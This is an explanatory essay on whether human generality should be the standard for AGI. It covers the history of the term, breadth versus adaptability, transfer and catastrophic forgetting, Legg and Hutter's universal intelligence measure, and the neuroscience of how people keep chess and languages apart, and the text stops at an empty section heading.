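# Human Generality as the Standard for Artificial General Intelligence: Breadth, Transfer, Interference and Specialisation

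## What does it mean to call human intelligence general?

Human generality is the range of unrelated tasks that people can do or learn to do. For example, a woman might play chess at a club, speak English and Spanish, and cook dinner. A chess program very likely plays chess better than she does, but it can't speak either language or cook. It is a narrow system, meaning one that performs a single task or a small family of tasks, however well.

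Some AI researchers want a machine that is more like the woman in this respect, and since the early 2000s they have called it artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term has no agreed definition. Roughly, it means an AI system about as broad in ability as a person, or broader, but people who use the term disagree on whether such a system must already have the skills or only be able to learn them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) says that the field still has no clear framework for measuring how close it is to AGI.

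### Where the term AGI came from

In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces the popularity of the term "artificial general intelligence" to frustration among some researchers in the late 1990s and early 2000s, the period of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. They felt that their colleagues were putting too much effort into single tasks such as games and had lost sight of the original aim of building a broadly capable machine.

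In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on broadly capable AI under the provisional title "Real AI". He thought this too controversial and asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". "Strong AI" was already in use, but it implied that existing programs such as Deep Blue were weak, which seemed unfair, and philosophers already used it for the view that a system which behaves as if it had a mind really has one. Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can take over in essentially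 any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence.

*Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel's opening chapter of the book, contrasts "narrow AI" (programs for chess, medical diagnosis, driving or algebra) with the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in a variety of domains. Pennachin and Goertzel doubted that solving narrow problems one at a time would add up to general intelligence, because the best way to build a piece of a mind in isolation is often not the best way to build it as part of a whole. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, told Scientific American that the term was "a pejorative" that divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time. She notes that much of the supposedly narrow work, including game-playing, later helped the field. She may well be right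 about that history, but the distinction between a person and a chess program still holds.

### One adult, one learner and all of humanity

People who call human intelligence general could mean its breadth, the range of tasks that one adult can already do. They could also mean its adaptability, which depends on how many new tasks a person could learn and how little experience each would take. Or they could mean what humanity has achieved collectively over centuries, with tools, writing and schools. These meanings are easy to confuse in arguments about AGI, and evidence for one kind of generality is often poor evidence for another.

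The woman cannot speak Polish, but she could presumably learn it, as she learned Spanish. The claim about adaptability is therefore true for Polish, although the claim about breadth is false. If a brain injury stopped her from learning anything new but left her chess, languages and recipes intact, she would keep her breadth but lose her adaptability.

Humans can achieve together what no one of them could do, or learn to do, alone. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, points out that a peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale can go miles below the surface, and that humans have flown faster and dived deeper than either in machines they designed. No single person can mine the ore, make the steel, design the engine and pilot the craft, and one lifetime would be too short to learn all those trades to the standard required.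 The essay credits the feat to the versatility of human minds. This is partly right, since a species of poor learners would have no engineers, but the feat also depended heavily on division of labour and stored knowledge. Comparing one AI system with "humans, who build submarines" therefore means comparing it with a civilisation rather than a person.

Conversely, in a small foraging band, one adult may know most of what the band knows, including how to track an animal, set a trap, prepare food and tell the stories. Her knowledge may be broader than that of a welder in a submarine yard, even though her band has built nothing as complex as a submarine.

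What one person could learn also depends on what others have already worked out. The psychologist Gary Lupyan told Scientific American that children who learn basic programming or pass a calculus class have done something that was impossible for anyone a few hundred years ago. He does not conclude that the children are more intelligent than adults of the past, since knowledge has accumulated and schools have changed what they teach. An ordinary person in 1500 could probably have learned calculus from a modern teacher, but not with the teaching then available, so a claim about human adaptability is incomplete unless it specifies what teaching is available.

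A claim of breadth must also state its conditions. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human-level" has no fixed meaning, because people differ in ability, culture, schooling and access to tools, and nobody has settled which tasks to count or how to combine them. This is a good objection to the bare phrase, but a weaker one to a comparison that specifies its terms. *Physical AI* (2026), a work on machines that act in the physical world, in effect supplies those terms by treating generality as always relative to a stated scope, a standard of performance and a budget of resources. The woman counts as a chess player by her club's standard, but not by a grandmaster's. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes the more radical complaint that human generality is not truly general.

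### Breadth and adaptability as targets for a machine

Each of the three claims has a counterpart among definitions of AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI by breadth, as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as wide-ranging and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Other definitions emphasise adaptability, and require a system that could learn any intellectual task a human can, given a reasonable amount of experience. Gubrud's definition is closest to collective achievement, because no single person could fill every post in industry and the armed forces. He also saw that a machine might meet such a standard by a different route, because an operator could copy a trained machine, whereas each new human specialist needs some twenty years of education.

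*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) finds a weakness in each of the first two approaches. A list of tasks can always be extended, and a system with enough narrow skills could nearly satisfy it while lacking what the definition was meant to capture. Requiring a system to learn leaves open what counts as learning. People disagree, for example, on whether a chatbot is learning when it picks up a task from a few examples in the user's message. A system with broad enough training might also appear to learn something that its training had, in effect, already covered.

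We should therefore look for evidence of both breadth and adaptability. According to *Physical AI*, neither is strong evidence of the other, because a system with many skills may be unable to learn more, and one that learns quickly may do so only among closely related tasks. A collection of a thousand separate programs, one for chess, one for Spanish, one for recipes, is broad, but an engineer has to add each new skill. A program that masters any new board game in an afternoon is adaptable, but only across board games.

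The difference can be hard to see from outside. The essay at If Anyone Builds It imagines two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the route to each place she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well get to the hardware store faster, and a test limited to familiar errands would rank her first. But Beth is the one who can find an address that neither of them has visited.

How unfamiliar the new situation is also matters. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) grades systems by how much novelty they can handle. A classifier that can label new photographs of cats and dogs after seeing many like them is at the low end. A robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen ranks higher because it can handle a new situation within one broad domain. Systems at the top can take on tasks that share only abstract features with anything they have met. The woman's move from chess to Spanish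 belongs at this level, as does the ability to "broadly generalize to fundamentally new areas", which Wang and Goertzel include in their account of AGI in *Introduction*.

### Does learning chess prevent learning a language?

A person can have a broad range of skills only if those skills can coexist. For example, learning chess does not prevent people from learning a language. But this does not rule out interference, since chess could make a language twice as hard to learn without preventing anyone from learning it. It also leaves open whether learning chess affects the languages a person already speaks.

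Suppose the woman learned Spanish as a child, took up chess at thirty and starts Polish at forty. Transfer is the effect of learning one task on another, and harmful transfer is called interference. *Rethinking Continual Learning for Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2019) calls these effects forward when an earlier task influences a later one, and backward when a later task influences an earlier one. Chess could then have any of the following effects.

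| | Chess does harm | Chess makes no difference | Chess helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spanish, known before chess** | Backward interference: her Spanish gets worse | Her Spanish stays as it was | Positive backward transfer: her Spanish improves without extra practice |
| **Polish, begun after chess** | Forward interference: she needs more lessons than she would have without chess | She needs the same number of lessons | Positive forward transfer: she needs fewer lessons |

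The table includes the possibility that learning chess could make a person forget Spanish, which nobody expects, because artificial learners do suffer losses of that sort. When a neural network abruptly loses an old skill on learning a new one, this is called catastrophic forgetting. Continual learning means learning tasks one after another while keeping the earlier ones, and people are good at it. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* gives the example of someone who learns to sort fruit by size and then by colour, without the second rule overwriting the first.

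Lost study time is different from interference. If the woman spends an hour on chess every evening, she has one less hour for Polish, and after a year her Polish will be worse than it would have been. An hour of gardening would have the same effect. To test whether chess itself interferes with her Polish, one should compare her progress per hour of Polish study, not per year, with that of a similar person who never played. Disuse creates a similar problem for the Spanish row. Spanish that she has not spoken for a year may fade whether she spent the year on chess or on television, so the right comparison is with someone who neglected Spanish for as long and learned nothing new.

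Transfer also depends on how similar the tasks are. Psychologists call transfer near when the two learning contexts are alike and far when they are not, and *Multitask learning over shared subspaces* treats this distinction as a matter of distance. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) taught people and networks one rule-based task, then another, and retested them on the first. When the tasks were similar, both people and networks showed more transfer to the second task but also more interference with the first.

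### The same question for a neural network

A neural network is a program built from many simple, connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, the network receives an example, such as a chess position, and produces an output, such as a move. A formula measures how far that output is from the desired one, and the training procedure shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over many examples. A language model is a neural network first trained to predict text, then usually trained further to follow instructions and reason.

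Standard training assumes that all the examples come from one fixed source, in no particular order. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, observe that human life is nothing like this: people meet tasks in sequence and seldom see the same example twice. To study networks under more lifelike conditions, they test a network on every task each time it finishes learning one. Write R(i, j) for its score on task j just after it has learned task i. If task 1 is Spanish and task 2 is chess, backward transfer is

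R(2, 1) − R(1, 1),

the Spanish score after chess minus the Spanish score before it. A fall from 90 to 60 gives −30, which is interference. With more than two tasks, they average this difference over all but the last.

Suppose a network learns chess first and Polish second. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's measure of forward transfer is then R(1, 2), the network's Polish score after learning chess but *before its first Polish lesson*, minus the Polish score of an untrained network. A chess player who knows no Polish would score about zero with or without the chess, so the measure would show no transfer even if chess halved the number of lessons she needed. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato note that one can test more often, even after every example, and plot a learning curve. That curve is the better measure for the chess player because it would show whether she learned Polish faster.

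Interference between two tasks also differs from a loss of plasticity, which is the capacity of a brain or network to keep learning. A learner without plasticity struggles with every new task, whatever it learned before, but may keep its old skills, like the woman after her imagined injury. Plasticity also has drawbacks. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that young children learn quickly and flexibly but are poor long-term planners because their minds are changing so quickly. Learning quickly also doesn't guarantee a good memory for earlier tasks. *Rethinking Continual Learning for Autonomous Agents and Robots* points out that methods that let a machine handle a new task from one example, or none, do nothing to stop catastrophic forgetting. A machine could quickly learn chess, then Spanish, then cooking, but lose each skill as it learned the next.

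## Why take people as the standard for a general machine?

The case for measuring a general machine against people usually runs like this:

1. People are the clearest known case of broad, flexible intelligence.
2. A general machine should have whatever makes people a case of it.
3. The best available measure of that is the range of tasks that people can do or learn to do.
4. So human breadth or adaptability defines the target.

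Writers seldom state the third premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Chartres is a clear example of a cathedral, but a cathedral doesn't need two mismatched spires like the ones at Chartres. Similarly, people could be a clear example of general intelligence even if much of what they happen to be good at doesn't belong in its definition.

Critics dispute different premises. The AI researcher Yann LeCun denies the first, because he thinks people are specialised. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, want AI systems to perform well across many tasks but doubt that any single thing called intelligence explains such performance. In their example, engineers can aim to build a robot that plays handball, badminton and polo without supposing that all three draw on one "athletic intelligence". This is an objection to the second premise if "whatever makes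 people a case of it" means one underlying capacity, but not if it means only the range of things people can do.

The third premise has the most opponents. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), propose a measure of generality that makes no reference to people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), think no such measure will work, but they also call the human standard shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled.

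### From Descartes to the employment test

The idea that breadth separates people from machines is much older than computers. In *Discourse on the method* (1637), Descartes imagined machines that looked like people and copied their actions as closely as possible, and offered two tests for telling them from real people. One test was conversation. He thought a machine might cry out when touched, but could not arrange words to reply sensibly to whatever anyone said to it, as even the least intelligent people can.

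Descartes's other test was the range of things a machine could do. Such a machine might do many things as well as a person or better, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it was not acting from knowledge. He called reason "an universal instrument", available on every occasion, whereas a machine's organs "need a particular arrangement for each particular action". He concluded that no machine could in practice contain enough of these arrangements to cope with every situation in life.

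He also saw that great skill at one thing is poor evidence of reason. A clock made of wheels and weights keeps time better than any person. Some animals outdo people at certain tasks and show no ability at all in others, and Descartes took this unevenness as a sign that they had no reason. (He was surely too hard on animals.)

AI researchers have kept Descartes's test of range but rejected his prediction that machines must fail it. He assumed that a machine would need new parts for each new kind of action. Nilsson (2008), in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, quotes Alan Turing's reply that a single machine of the right kind can do the work of all the others. Such a machine needs no new parts for a new job, but someone still has to supply a new program.

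In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an "employment test", which Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes. AI programs pass if they can do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction of those jobs they can do measures progress. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ranks this test as more demanding than Goertzel's proposal that a robot should enrol at a university, attend classes like everyone else and earn a degree.

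Nilsson argued that engineers should pass the employment test with general-purpose systems that people could teach, rather than with one special-purpose program per job. The same system might then learn any of the thousands of jobs that humans do, so his target includes adaptability as well as breadth. Like Gubrud's definition, it also exceeds what any one person could manage. Paid work is only a rough guide to human breadth, since people also do unpaid things such as chatting with their neighbours and cooking their own dinners.

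More recent definitions choose other groups of people and other tasks. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues start from the first premise almost word for word, calling humans the only existing example of general intelligence. They compare a machine with a well-educated adult by adapting the tests that psychologists give to people. They leave out physical skills and the pooled expertise of many specialists, and they distinguish "human-level AI" from "economy-level AI". A machine that cannot weld could therefore meet their definition, but it would lose marks on the employment test.

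In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind, including Legg, described AGI as AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote this as a typical formulation. Because of the word "most", a system with a vast range of skills might qualify even if it couldn't retain anything new from one day to the next, depending on how one counts the tasks. It would not qualify under the definition given by Hendrycks and colleagues, who treat the ability to store new memories as one of ten necessary areas. Both definitions take people as the standard, but a machine could meet the first without meeting the second.

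### What chess skill shows about a person and about a machine

If a newcomer beats everyone at the chess club, the other members can reasonably guess that she could learn other difficult things. In the 1970s many researchers expected skill at chess to be equally good evidence of general ability in a machine. Allen Newell, a psychologist and computer science pioneer, wrote in 1973 that chess involves reasoning, search, perception, memory, planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, including study from books. Chollet, who quotes the passage, thinks it rested on the assumption that a machine would need these general abilities to play well.

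Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 without most of the abilities that people use to play chess. It used tree search, working through possible moves, replies and replies to those replies, assuming that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for Deep Blue. According to Chollet, the project taught researchers how to build a chess program and very little about human thought. The program and what they learned from it were useful only for similar board games.

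Newell's list may describe well how people play chess, but a task may not require the abilities people use for it. Someone with general abilities can apply them to chess and many other things. But Chollet sees "no clear path from the specific to the general", because an engineer who only wants to win at chess will take whatever shortcuts are available, and those shortcuts may have no other use.

The inference works for people because a strong chess player must have learned the game, and the ability to learn something so complicated is very unlikely to be useful only for chess. Her skill is therefore evidence of adaptability. It is weaker evidence of breadth, since she may have spent so long on chess that she learned little else. In Deep Blue's case, the engineers did most of the learning. Chollet compares a program of this kind to the ink and paper used to write down a proof.

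Tests designed for people have the same weakness when a machine takes them. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, points out that their designers assume that everyone who takes them shares the basic features of human intelligence. Legg and Hutter, in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, likewise call ordinary intelligence tests clearly inappropriate for a monkey or a new learning algorithm. Chollet gives the example of ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric puzzles like those in IQ tests. Its programmer, Thomas Evans, had worked out how to solve such puzzles and coded the solution, so the score reflected his ability more than the program's.

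A machine can also gain a skill through far more practice than a person could fit into a lifetime. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat some of the best human players. But it could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably, which would be very unlikely to happen to a person who had beaten the champions.

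Chess skill in a machine could still be good evidence of wider ability if we knew how the machine had learned it. A program that learned chess from a beginner's book and a few dozen games, with no help from its developers, would have done roughly what a person does. We could also test for wider ability by changing the rules. *Universal Intelligence* points out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player under altered rules, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had done a lot of work on it. Chollet's argument is also mainly about single tasks, and training one system on thousands of different tasks might produce something more general than training it on chess.

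### A standard without people: universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter's alternative starts from an informal definition. They collected about seventy definitions of intelligence and summarised them as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent here is anything that chooses actions, including a person or a program, and an environment is anything that responds to those actions. They then asked how an agent would do in every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, and combined the results into one number:

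Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

The symbols have the following meanings.

- **π** is the agent. Formally it is a rule for choosing the next action, given everything that the agent has seen, done and received so far.
- **μ** is one environment. It sends the agent observations and rewards, and the rewards define the goal.
- **E** is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer program could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
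- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment. It lies between 0 and 1.
- **K(μ)** is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight that the environment gets. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.
- **Υ(π)** is the agent's universal intelligence, the sum of all its weighted rewards.

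One of Legg and Hutter's examples of an environment is a game of guessing how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, a good player will notice and change her guess. Suppose, using made-up figures, that describing this game takes 20 bits and describing chess takes 120. A simple program that learns which guesses pay off, and earns half the available reward, would add 0.5 × 2^(−20), or 2^(−21), to its score. Deep Blue, with a perfect record at chess, would add 2^(−120). The coin game would contribute 2^99 times as much as chess, which is more than a billion billion billion times.

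This is why Deep Blue has a very low universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter compare it with an agent that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward after which observations, and usually repeats the best one. That agent would lose to Deep Blue at chess, but it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment, so its overall score is higher.

Legg and Hutter had to weight environments unequally, because a fixed total cannot be shared equally among infinitely many of them. They give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then 58. The correct answer on an intelligence test is 10, which Legg and Hutter take as a sign that we regard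 a preference for simplicity as intelligent. An agent that shares this preference will tend to do well on their measure.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because nobody can calculate K for every environment. Proving that a program is the shortest description of something requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time and others never stop, and Turing proved that no general method can tell which are which. Finding a short description therefore gives an upper limit on K, but in general not its exact value. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Legg and Hutter suggest that a practical test could generate environments at random, try the agent in each and weight the results by the length of the program. They do not think the lack of an exact calculation counts against the definition, since mathematicians define randomness in a way that no finite set of tests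 can fully check.

People have no special place on this scale. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments, but note that much of the brain is set up to handle information from human sense organs. They wonder whether a person would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms. AIXI has the highest possible score, but it is a theoretical agent that nobody could build because it too relies on K.

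The measure avoids human bias but has drawbacks. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the measure's appeal to Occam's razor, and there is reason to doubt that step, because a rule for choosing between explanations may be sensible without determining how much each kind of success should count. The woman's kitchen, chess club and conversations in Spanish are all complicated environments, so the measure gives them tiny weights, and nearly everything that made her look general barely affects her score.

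The weights also depend on the programming language used for the descriptions. If a change of language makes the description of one environment 10 bits longer, its weight falls by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter admit that such a change can alter which of two agents scores higher. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the language is simple, but they had found no elegant way to remove it, so even a measure that leaves people out requires someone to choose a language.

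### Is the human standard arbitrary?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint that the standard shifts is partly about chess. People treated mastery of chess as a high point of human intellect until a machine achieved it, and then decided that it wasn't enough. The writer Pamela McCorduck described critics who answered each new success in AI with "that's not thinking". Wounded pride may well explain some of this, but Chollet's account of Deep Blue gives a better reason to stop using chess as a test. If researchers cared about chess because they took it as a sign of general ability, and Deep Blue then showed that a machine could play without general ability, they were right to look for that ability in other ways.

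The charge of vagueness is harder to answer. Suppose a typical person scores 80 for both language and handling objects. System A scores 90 for language and 30 for handling objects, and system B scores 60 for both. If the two abilities count equally, A and B tie at 60. If language gets 60 percent of the weight, A leads by 66 to 60, and if it gets 40 percent, B leads by 60 to 54. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that for any formula that gives a precise score, another will be about as plausible but give a very different score. This seems right for A and B. But a system that scored at least 80 for both abilities would match the typical person under any weights. So once someone has chosen which abilities to count, it can be clear that a machine meets the human standard if it equals people at all of them, even though it may be vague how close other machines come.

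Their remaining complaint is that the standard is unprincipled because it is anthropocentric: it treats human concerns as the measure of everything. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, so why not use apes? People learn languages easily, but they have small working memories and are slow at arithmetic. A standard based on human abilities rewards a machine for sharing our strengths and gives it little credit for strengths we lack. A dolphin would make the same sort of mistake if it judged people by how well they communicate through echolocation.

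Goertzel has a practical reply, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves report. He agrees that AGI is an abstract idea with no essential tie to human beings, but says researchers concentrate on human-level AGI because a more concrete target makes it easier to evaluate and compare systems. We can watch people learn to cook and ask a machine to do the same, whereas nobody can observe AIXI. This is a good reason to use people as a yardstick, though it doesn't show that human-level ability is a natural boundary.

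Chollet goes further and calls a human frame of reference necessary. He argues that intelligence is always relative to a scope, the range of tasks over which it is measured, and that no scope is naturally the correct one. Test designers have to choose, and Chollet thinks the tasks relevant to people are the only range we can currently approach and assess meaningfully. He therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to put all intelligence on a single absolute scale. He accepts that human intelligence is highly specialised, so his defence of the standard does not depend on people being general in any absolute sense. The measure that Dhar and colleagues propose, average performance over a range of tasks, also requires someone to decide which tasks to include and how often each should come up.

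The word "necessary" is probably too strong, since one could measure a machine against the tasks of a dolphin or a warehouse instead. Human tasks are a sensible choice because most people who want a general machine want it to do things that matter to people. Apes are a worse standard for that purpose, so the choice is not arbitrary. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also hold that general intelligence is relative to the goals and environments of interest. They object mainly to treating one such choice as an objective scale on which every mind has a place.

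Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect the human standard to mislead us about how machines will develop. They call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange intelligence", better than people in some areas, worse in others, and capable of both brilliant work and absurd mistakes within the same area. An image classifier that is usually accurate may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. The same mistake would be worrying in a person, but people fall for optical illusions that might look just as ridiculous to a machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that neither one bizarre failure nor a high IQ test score shows whether a system has general intelligence.

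If they are right, a machine's abilities may never resemble a person's. It could be far better than people at most tasks while still failing at a few that any adult finds easy. It would not yet be AGI on a strict human standard, which requires a machine to match people at everything. A government that waited for a machine to meet that standard before taking such machines seriously could wait too long.

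## Why can a person who has learned chess still learn a language?

Many strong chess players speak two or more languages, so learning chess does not prevent people from learning a language. The reason is less obvious, because both skills depend on connections between neurons in the same brain. Learning changes those connections, so one might expect each new skill to damage the older ones.

There are four main possible explanations. Chess and language may depend on largely different cues and brain circuits. Memory may have room for both. The brain may work new memories into its existing knowledge slowly enough to leave that knowledge intact. A person may also use context to recognise which skill she needs at the moment. All four could be partly true, but some have much better evidence than others.

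### Different cues and different brain circuits

The woman responds to a chess position with a move and to a question in Polish with words. If nothing in one situation reminds her of the other, she has little chance to mix them up. Experiments with word lists support this idea. *Short-Term Reductions in Retroactive Inhibition as a Function of Unreinforced Recall* (Delprato, 1968) describes one by Postman, Keppel and Stark, in which people learned an answer to each of several cues and then learned new answers to the same cues. They forgot much less of the first list when the two sets of answers were of different kinds, such as adjectives and letters, than when both were adjectives.

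Chess and Polish differ in their cues as well as their answers, so we should expect even less loss, though there may still be some. According to Delprato, people forget some of a first list even when the second list has new cues and new answers, perhaps because the laboratory acts as a cue for both.

Brain imaging gives more direct evidence about circuits. Fedorenko, Behr and Kanwisher (2011), in *Functional specificity for high-level linguistic processing in the human brain*, first located the language network, the set of areas that respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of made-up words. They located it separately in each volunteer because its position varies slightly between brains. These areas responded little or not at all when the volunteers did arithmetic, held items in working memory, did tasks that required resisting a tempting response, or listened to music.

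Computer code is a harder test, because programs have a vocabulary and a grammar. Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020), in *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, scanned programmers as they worked out what short programs would do. The language network responded weakly or not at all. The multiple-demand network, a set of areas that become active in many kinds of difficult task, responded strongly.

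Neither study included chess, but choosing a chess move seems more like doing arithmetic or reading code than like understanding a sentence, so chess probably makes little use of the language network. But chess and Polish lessons may well both use the multiple-demand network, because an adult studying grammar has to concentrate and hold several things in mind. There is therefore strong evidence that *understanding* a language has its own circuits, but weaker evidence that *learning* one does. The existence of one specialised network also does not show that the whole mind consists of specialised modules.

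Separation also occurs among neurons within a single brain region. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield, 2022) describes an experiment in which macaques learned to sort the same pictures of animals in two ways. In the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, 29 percent of the neurons were active for only one way of sorting, and 2 percent were active for both. If two tasks that use identical pictures can depend on mostly different neurons, chess and Polish presumably can too. But the experiment doesn't show that this separation protected the monkeys' first skill.

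### Room in memory

A language takes up little space by the standards of a computer. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, reached the figure in their title by adding up rough estimates for the sounds, words, meanings and grammar of English. Nobody knows how much a human brain can hold, so we can't say what fraction this is. But some people speak ten languages, and there is no sign that learning the tenth pushes out the first for lack of room. The woman therefore probably has room for both chess and Polish.

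Capacity alone would not protect her Spanish or her chess, though. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* describes a small neural network that had to learn two ways of sorting the same images. When examples of the two tasks were mixed together, it learned both perfectly. When it trained on one task at a time, learning the second destroyed its ability to do the first. The network had the same capacity in both cases, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the loss. People need ample capacity to keep both skills, but something else must also stop new learning from overwriting old.

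### Fast storage and slow consolidation

One possible explanation is the way the brain consolidates memories. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) proposed that mammals have two learning systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain, learns quickly, while the neocortex, the folded outer layer that handles most perception, language and reasoning, learns slowly. A later update of the theory (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) traces some of its ideas to the neuroscientist David Marr.

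Suppose that in her first Polish lesson the woman learns that *szachy* means chess. According to the theory, the following happens.

1. Hearing the word and understanding its meaning produces a pattern of activity across her neocortex. The connections there change slightly, but too little for her to remember the word from this one occasion.
2. Her hippocampus receives a compressed version of the pattern and stores it through much larger changes to its own connections. It uses relatively few neurons for each memory, so that similar events overlap less.
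3. The next day her teacher points to a chessboard. This is part of the original pattern, and her hippocampus fills in the rest and sends it back to the neocortex. She remembers the word.
4. The hippocampus also reactivates the pattern when she rehearses the word, thinks back to the lesson or sleeps. This is replay. Each reactivation changes the connections in her neocortex a little more.
5. Eventually these small changes add up, and her neocortex can produce the word without help from the hippocampus.

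McClelland and colleagues use a simulation to explain why the neocortex doesn't just learn the word at once. They trained a neural network on facts about plants and animals, such as that robins can fly, and then taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but cannot fly. When they trained it on the penguin facts alone, it learned them quickly but began to treat other animals, and to some extent plants, as if they could swim but not fly. When they mixed the penguin facts with the old ones, it learned about penguins more slowly, but its other knowledge was barely affected.

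On this theory, the woman can remember a new Polish word tomorrow because her hippocampus stored it quickly. Replay spreads the word's effects on her neocortex over weeks or years, in between her games of chess and conversations in Spanish, so no burst of Polish study changes the cortex enough to damage what she already knows.

Much of the evidence comes from people with brain damage. In the 1950s a surgeon operated on both sides of the brain of a patient known as HM, removing large parts of the hippocampus and nearby tissue. Afterwards HM could barely form new memories of events, and he had lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation. But his intellect was intact, and he seemed to remember the more distant past normally. In some severe cases, patients with such damage have lost memories going back 15 years or more but kept older ones.

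Experiments on animals show the same pattern more clearly. In two studies, rats whose hippocampus was damaged within a day of learning performed at chance, while rats whose hippocampus was damaged later did much better. Forgetting alone should have made the second group do worse, because their memories were older when the damage occurred. Their memories must have become less dependent on the hippocampus before then.

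Recordings from rats also provide evidence of replay. Hippocampal cells that tend to fire together while a rat explores a new place also tend to fire together when it later rests or sleeps, but not during sleep before the exploration. In 1995, however, McClelland and colleagues acknowledged that there was little direct evidence that the hippocampus reinstates these patterns in the neocortex, as the theory requires.

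There is strong evidence that memories of facts and events depend on the hippocampus at first and less later. The claim that slow consolidation prevents interference rests more on simulations, and not all neuroscientists accept the theory. It also explains some kinds of learning better than others. Patients with hippocampal damage can still acquire skills that build up over many sessions, such as tracing a figure while watching their hand in a mirror. They also learn the rules of an artificial grammar from examples as well as other people do. The woman may therefore need her hippocampus to learn Polish words and chess openings, but less to sense whether a sentence is grammatical or a position is strong. Her brain would have to protect those skills in some other way, perhaps by learning them slowly from the start.

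### Knowing which skill is wanted

Context could also help people keep skills apart. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* reanalyses an experiment in which people decided which trees to plant in two gardens. In the north garden a tree's success depended on how leafy it was, and in the south garden on how many branches it had. The same tree could therefore be a good choice in one garden and a bad one in the other. Each trial began with a picture of the garden, so people knew which one they were planting in.

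Some people practised in one garden for a long stretch and then in the other, while others practised with the garden changing unpredictably from trial to trial. On a final test that mixed the two gardens, the people who had practised in one garden at a time did better, even though the others had far more practice at switching. Flesch and colleagues report that separate practice helped people apply each rule only in the garden where it belonged.

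The small neural network that lost its first skill did a simplified version of this task, and it also received a signal indicating which task it was on. But while it practised one task at a time, the signal made no difference to the right answer, so the network never learned to use it. On the test, it treated the first task as if it were the second. People evidently did something with the garden pictures that the network did not do with its signal.

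A modified network came closer to human performance. Its task signal partly carried over from one trial to the next, and an extra learning step strengthened the connections between that signal and the units useful for the task. As a result, each task came to use its own set of units. This shows one way a brain could use context, although it doesn't show that brains do it this way.

There is good evidence that context matters in people. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex tend to choose the wrong task for the situation, and healthy people are slower and less accurate just after they switch tasks. But context is probably not the main reason a person can know both chess and Polish, because the two are hard to confuse. Context matters more for Spanish and Polish. Someone who speaks both knows two words for a cup, and can tell which one to use only from who they are talking to.

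### How much do people interfere with their own memories?

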